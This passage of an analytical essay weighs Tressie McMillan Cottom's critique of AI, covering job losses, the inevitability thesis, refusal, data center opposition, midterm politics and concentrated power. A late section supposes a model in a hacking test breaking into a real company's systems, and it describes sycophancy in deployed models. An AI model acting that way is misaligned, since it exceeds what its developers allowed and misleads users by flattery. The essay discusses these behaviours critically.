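European evidence is broadly similar. Gizmodo reports that the Irish government found AI has affected the labor market mainly through hiring, not the loss of existing jobs. The French Treasury sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France and found that 67 percent of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of these users had seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years.

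Employers are hiring fewer beginners even though beginners gained most from AI in the customer-support study, and the productivity gains may help explain why. A company whose agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work if the number of problems stays the same, and the easiest way to cut those hours is to stop replacing people who leave. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites customer service as one example of an occupation where young workers have lost ground while older ones have held steady or gained.

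### Can a mediocre technology do so much harm?

A technology can be mediocre and still threaten universities and jobs. The $9 machine in the earlier example barely saves the firm money but still costs workers their wages. McMillan Cottom adds that managers act on what they believe about AI, or on what it helps them justify. Gizmodo describes "AI-first" policies at the software companies Shopify and Duolingo, and says that the accounting firm PwC dropped plans to hire 100,000 people and that its global chairman cited AI. These decisions show how much executives expect of AI, though the executives may also have seen it work.

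Her account is less convincing about how long the harm would last. A company that replaces good staff with a poor machine should lose customers, which gives it a reason to hire people again. Universities and government agencies face less of this pressure, because students rarely change college over one bad course and citizens cannot switch to another tax office. It is also hard to measure what a professor or a civil servant contributes, so a harmful job cut can go unnoticed for years. Her argument is therefore stronger for the public institutions she writes about most than for companies with competitors.

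A simpler explanation than hers is that AI replaces workers because it is good at the job. The best way to test the two explanations would be to follow employers after they cut staff. If AI is doing the work well, output and quality should not fall. If managers acted on hype, errors and complaints should rise, the remaining staff should work longer hours, and some employers should start hiring again. The timing of the cuts would also help, because a company that cuts jobs before its staff have used the tool cannot be responding to results.

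In computer programming, AI currently seems more likely to be doing the job well. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that programming employment has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States while the value the industry produces has risen. The Stanford finding that declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks also supports this explanation, since cuts based only on hype would have less reason to follow actual use. The layoffs that employers wrongly blame on AI support McMillan Cottom's explanation instead, as do the French firms that expect to cut jobs before most of them have seen any gain. Each explanation is probably true of some employers, and McMillan Cottom's fits better where nobody checks whether the work is still getting done.

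## Inevitability, refusal and AI as a form of political power

Employers and governments can use AI badly for years if the people affected believe they have no say in it. McMillan Cottom attacked that belief in late 2025, in a public conversation with Jason Reynolds at the Urban Consulate in Detroit. Wilkins (2025), in *Professor Warns That the Wealthy Are Trying to Use AI*, quotes her as saying that when people sell the future as already settled, "it's because it is deeply unsettled". She described the promised AI future as a "collective anxiety" among very wealthy, powerful people about how well they will be able to control everyone else. If the public accepts that future, she said, "then we will create that for them", and her "most daring idea" was to refuse.

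Joe Wilkins, who covers technology for Futurism, goes further than McMillan Cottom. He writes that billionaires are using AI "to seize total control of humanity", whereas she described a worry about control. He also suggests that AI's boosters and "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, both take an AI-dominated future for granted. She does not mention doomers in the remarks he quotes.

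### How inevitability persuades

The inevitability thesis is the claim that an AI-dominated future is already settled and people can only adapt to it. Believing this can change what people do even if they dislike that future. Suppose a company wants to build a data center, a large building full of computers that run AI, in one of ten neighboring towns. Wherever it is built, it will raise each town's electricity bills by $1 million a year, and it will pay its host town $600,000 a year in taxes. A town that thinks it can stop the project should refuse, because hosting would leave it $400,000 a year worse off. But a town that expects a neighbor to say yes would lose $1 million a year by refusing, so hosting looks like the better deal. If all ten towns reason this way, the company can build in any of them, and the project goes ahead because the towns believed it would.

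The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar argument in The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*. She argues that when an executive says AI will soon do your job, the forecast works as a command. People who believe it buy the product and reorganize their companies around it, which helps make the forecast true.

McMillan Cottom's rule that a future sold as settled must be unsettled is too broad. A demographer who says that a country's population will age may have no doubts about it. The rule works best when the outcome depends on the listeners' consent, as it does when a company needs a building permit. It works less well for the existence of AI, which no single audience can end by withholding consent. Word In Black (2026) covered a debate on whether AI is hurting Black America, in which one speaker called AI "a system that is here to stay" and urged Black people to harness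 it. The discussion also covered what Black people would need to build their own language models. People can evidently think that AI is permanent and still regard its ownership as an open question.

Her claim about anxiety concerns wealthy people's motives, but the remarks Wilkins quotes include no evidence for it. An investor may simply expect to make money. *The AI curse* (2026), a Korea Times essay on data centers in northern Virginia, gives a better reason to connect AI with control. It argues that democracy rests on mutual dependence, because elites need ordinary people's labor, taxes and consent, and that AI could reduce that need.

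This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. If AI is as mediocre as McMillan Cottom said in March 2025, employers will still need workers, who will keep their leverage. She can avoid the contradiction, because people may be anxious about control without owning a machine that provides it. But then the danger comes mainly from what powerful people do with their money and influence, and AI is partly an excuse.

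Fear of AI is also common among people who aren't wealthy. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders note that Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly, and who expect it to harm society, far outnumber those who disagree. This doesn't contradict McMillan Cottom, whose claim is about a particular worry, whether the powerful can keep control. Somebody who fears being replaced at work may be afraid of the future she describes.

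### What she refuses

McMillan Cottom answers the inevitability thesis with refusal, which means declining to accept or help build the future the thesis describes. Refusal need not mean giving up the software, and she uses plenty of new technology herself. In Detroit, she said that the "post-human future" others propose will still have human beings in it, "who will just be treated inhumanely". She refused that treatment and thought everyone else could too.

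She also told the audience that "being Black is an act of refusal" and that others should learn how to refuse from Black people. Wilkins reports that she compared the AI future to chattel slavery, which the wealthy of its day had presented as preordained. The comparison shows that a powerful class can be wrong about what is permanent, but it is less useful as a guide to how to win. Enslaved people resisted and escaped, but abolition in the United States also took a political movement, a civil war and a constitutional amendment. Refusing AI's terms would presumably require organizations and laws too, which she did not discuss, at least in Wilkins's account.

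### Data centers and the Democrats

In a June 2026 column, McMillan Cottom describes the opposition to data centers, using polls, local moratoriums (temporary bans on construction) and meetings she observed in North Carolina. She connects the opposition with people's sense of political powerlessness and thinks it gives Democrats an opportunity.

The opposition is broad. The Korea Times reports that in a Gallup survey from March, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their own area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it. When Gallup released the poll in May, Democracy Now! noted that the opposition spanned the political spectrum. It has also had results. According to Spotlight PA (2026), at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion stalled or were blocked in the first three months of the year.

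The protests against data centers also lend some support to her point about powerlessness. In The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For*, one observer of the protests says that many people correctly see that the construction boom does not serve them, and that they feel "shut out of critical conversations" about their own community's resources. Residents can speak at a zoning meeting even if they have no vote on how their employers use AI, and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life.

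McMillan Cottom attributes Democratic leaders' caution to money, the inevitability thesis and centrism. She puts the technology industry's election spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Brookings gives a lower figure, tens of millions, but only for what industry leaders were putting into super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) to shape AI policy. The spending shows what the industry wants, but neither figure shows that a particular Democrat changed position because of it.

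Democrats could be cautious even without donations if they believe AI's expansion is inevitable. A politician who thinks data centers are coming anyway has the same choice as a town in the example above, and may prefer to negotiate for jobs and tax revenue.

Centrism is probably the weakest of the three strategies, whatever its appeal to party leaders. It usually assumes that moderate voters stand somewhere between the two parties, which was not true of moderate Republicans on data centers. In survey data cited by Spotlight PA, 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their local area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans, which put the conservatives closer to Democrats. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, was not sure he had ever seen a chart like it. A Democrat who softened her position to win over Republicans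 could please the moderates but lose the conservatives who already agreed with her.

Not all Democrats were cautious. McMillan Cottom's column also assesses proposals from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and from Representatives Ro Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Democratic governors differed on data center moratoriums. Janet Mills of Maine vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Later in the year, the newsletter *From the Eddy*, citing Politico, reported that Kathy Hochul of New York was enacting the first statewide pause on building large data centers.

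Local refusal has a serious weakness, because a company can often build somewhere else. The magazine Convergence describes how a largely white community in Georgia defeated a planned data center, which then moved to a Black community in South Carolina. The case is a problem for McMillan Cottom's hope that these fights can hold a coalition together, since one group's victory put the burden on another. Grossmann (2026), in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, sees this as a familiar political constraint, in which powerful people tend to shift harms onto those who lack the power to object. A statewide pause prevents companies from moving projects within the state, but they can still move them to another state.

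### The midterms

In The New Republic's *Transcript*, an interview from the same month, the writer Astra Taylor agrees with McMillan Cottom about the electoral potential, calling the growing opposition to AI a huge opportunity for the Democratic Party. Eric Levitz had already argued against such optimism in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). He was answering Democratic politicians and strategists who, in Politico's words, wanted the party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". They argued that voters disliked AI, blamed data centers for high energy costs and feared for their jobs, and that the Trump administration was too close to the industry to take up these complaints.

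Levitz published his essay in December 2025, before most of the evidence in McMillan Cottom's favor existed. Some of that evidence comes from elections. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every city council member running for re-election who had supported a local data center, although the project went ahead while opponents sued. But people in Festus were voting on a building near their homes. In a race for Congress, they would also be thinking about prices, immigration and the president. People who tell pollsters they oppose data centers won't necessarily change their vote over them.

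The part of her claim about Democrats is more doubtful. The New York Times' *The Data Center Backlash Bursts Into the Midterms* (2026) found that by late August many Democrats and a growing number of Republicans were campaigning against the centers. If both candidates in a race oppose them, the issue cannot help either one much, however popular that position is.

Two days after the November vote, Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, announced that voters had dealt "a crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's hopes of lasting dominance. Duran, a committed opponent of the industry, named no races in his announcement. Even a national swing to the Democrats would be weak evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. To support McMillan Cottom's electoral claim, the results would have to show that Democrats who campaigned against data centers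 did better than similar Democrats who avoided the subject, especially where their Republican opponents defended them. Without that comparison, her claim remains plausible but unproven.

### Data politics

In her August 2026 column, McMillan Cottom extends the argument from buildings to government. She calls AI a political theory and uses the term "data politics" to describe how AI, concentrated money and political power are combined in the hands of a few unelected people.

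People who promote software often rely on a theory about who should make decisions. In their August essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time to listen to patients. The managers of the practice could instead use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. If the managers present the second outcome as unstoppable progress, they are also making a political claim that the choice belongs to them and not to doctors, patients or legislators. The use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency would raise the same question of who should make decisions about public money.

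Many people who do not share McMillan Cottom's politics worry about the same concentration. Brookings reports that lawmakers from both parties have warned that a handful of companies hold unprecedented amounts of capital, information and political power. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call this concentration society's greatest risk. They applaud the local campaigns but fear that a focus on data centers will distract people from that larger risk. Their concern barely applies to McMillan Cottom, who shifted her focus from data centers to the power behind them within two months.

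The phrase "data politics" would be more useful if it were more clearly defined. Rich companies have always lobbied, so a critic needs to show what AI adds to ordinary corporate influence. The Korea Times essay suggests one possibility, that a government or company that needs fewer people has less reason to listen to them. McMillan Cottom's own research on platforms suggests that a company can also make unequal treatment hard to prove by keeping its records secret. This would matter even more if the company were deciding who gets a public benefit.

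### Her argument and AI risk

If McMillan Cottom is right, the main danger of AI lies in who controls it and whether any institution can check them. Many AI researchers mean something different by AI risk. They worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about losing control of systems that do not, which some think could lead to human extinction. McMillan Cottom has made no known public statement on alignment, loss of control or extinction. Her remark about a "post-human future" comes closest, but it is about how some people would treat others.

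Other critics of the industry see warnings of an AI apocalypse as self-serving, but this position should not be attributed to McMillan Cottom. In her conversation with Duran, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argues that billionaires' warnings imply that AI will bring utopia if they control it and disaster if anyone else does. Gebru also recalls Elon Musk telling her in 2015 that AI could kill every human. That was years before ChatGPT, so at least some of the fear is probably sincere. A warning can also be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it.

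The best objection to the view that AI's danger lies in who owns it is that models can act against their developers' wishes under any owner. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation, but a setup error leaves the test connected to the internet and the model breaks into a real company's computers. The developer didn't want this, and the same thing could happen at a public university that ran the same model with the same faulty setup.

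McMillan Cottom could partly reply that people made the setup error in this example, and that an independent inspector might have caught it. Whether a company has to admit such incidents or can be made to stop testing also depends on institutions. But an inspector would still need technical methods for predicting what a model will do. Her account helps explain who should be able to stop a dangerous system, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recognize or repair one.

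The gap would matter more with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether it makes sense to say anyone could control such a system. He regards concentrated power as a real concern, but separate from the risks to human existence that he spends much of his time on. If nobody could control a superintelligence, giving it to a better owner would not help, and the only safe choice would be not to build it.

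Some people who fear extinction draw that conclusion. In his conversation for the Carnegie Endowment, Nate Soares argues that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless countries act together quickly, and the conversation covers whether the United States, China and other powers could agree to a worldwide freeze. Someone who believed the outcome was settled would have no reason to discuss a freeze, so Wilkins was wrong to suggest that doomers in general take an AI-dominated future for granted. Soares is also proposing a kind of refusal, though for reasons McMillan Cottom has not endorsed.

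### Refusing AI or redirecting it

Schneier and Sanders agree with much of McMillan Cottom's diagnosis but oppose responding with pauses on research or moratoriums on data centers. They argue that these measures confuse AI's technological problems, such as mixing up facts, with problems that capitalism causes, such as who pays for the energy. They think AI is already useful for a wide range of tasks, and they want governments to redirect it toward public benefit without slowing it down. Their remedies include taxing profits properly, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay AI's energy and environmental costs.

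Apertus, a Swiss AI model, has been offered as proof that another kind of development is possible. Public institutions built it on existing public computers, using renewable hydropower and data they had checked for licensing. Apertus supports McMillan Cottom's belief that the future is unsettled, but also shows that people can contest the industry's version of AI by building a different one. How well such a model can compete with the leading companies' products is a separate question.

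Schneier and Sanders draw too clear a line between technology and capitalism. They class sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models to flatter users. That choice has a plain commercial motive, so even if an engineer knew how to fix the problem, their employer might not want to. In this case, McMillan Cottom gets closer to the cause by asking who is in charge.

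Schneier and Sanders also say that China's success with freely available models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. This is a fair point against an American pause meant to stop AI from improving, because a pause in one country faces the same difficulty as a refusal by one town. It has less force against a county that wants to protect its water supply, because the county can do so regardless of what Chinese companies release.

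A moratorium may also be a way to win reforms. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that halting construction is the only leverage available for forcing democratic control over AI, rather than the end goal. "Only" is an exaggeration, since workers can strike and legislatures can tax. But companies have little reason to accept higher taxes or stricter rules from people who have nothing to withhold, and data centers need land, water, electricity and permission, which gives opponents something to withhold. Refusal makes more sense as a bargaining position than as a permanent state, although McMillan Cottom did not put it that way in Detroit.

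### The cost of being last

Shaun Harper, a professor of education, business and public policy at the University of Southern California, worries about people who never get the chance to use AI. In *AI will worsen racial disparities it didn’t create*, Harper (2026) writes that Black students "cannot again be the last" to receive technologies that white students have had for years. He has visited wealthy private schools where every student has a laptop, and schools with mostly Black and Latino students that had fewer and older computers. During the pandemic, many low-income students sat in cars outside libraries to use the free Wi-Fi. He fears that Black workers could be overrepresented in the jobs AI eliminates and underrepresented in the ones it creates.

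This is a strong objection to refusal if refusal means keeping AI away from students. A rich school can decline an AI tool and offer a tutor instead, but a poor school may have nothing else to offer, and its students could first encounter AI at a job interview.

McMillan Cottom can reply from her research on predatory inclusion that access is no benefit if the terms are bad. For-profit colleges also offered access, on bad terms, to people whom other institutions had left out. A school that replaces a teacher with a cheap chatbot could do the same, while one that gives teachers a well-designed AI tutor could help its students learn. The size of a school's AI budget would not show which it had done.

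Harper asks for more than access, however. He wants governments to disclose which schools and communities benefit from their AI spending, and he wants Black people to help create the technology. He also urges Black people to attend school board meetings, city council hearings and legislative sessions, and to have a say in which technologies their schools and workplaces use. A school board that took this advice would sometimes buy the software and sometimes refuse it.
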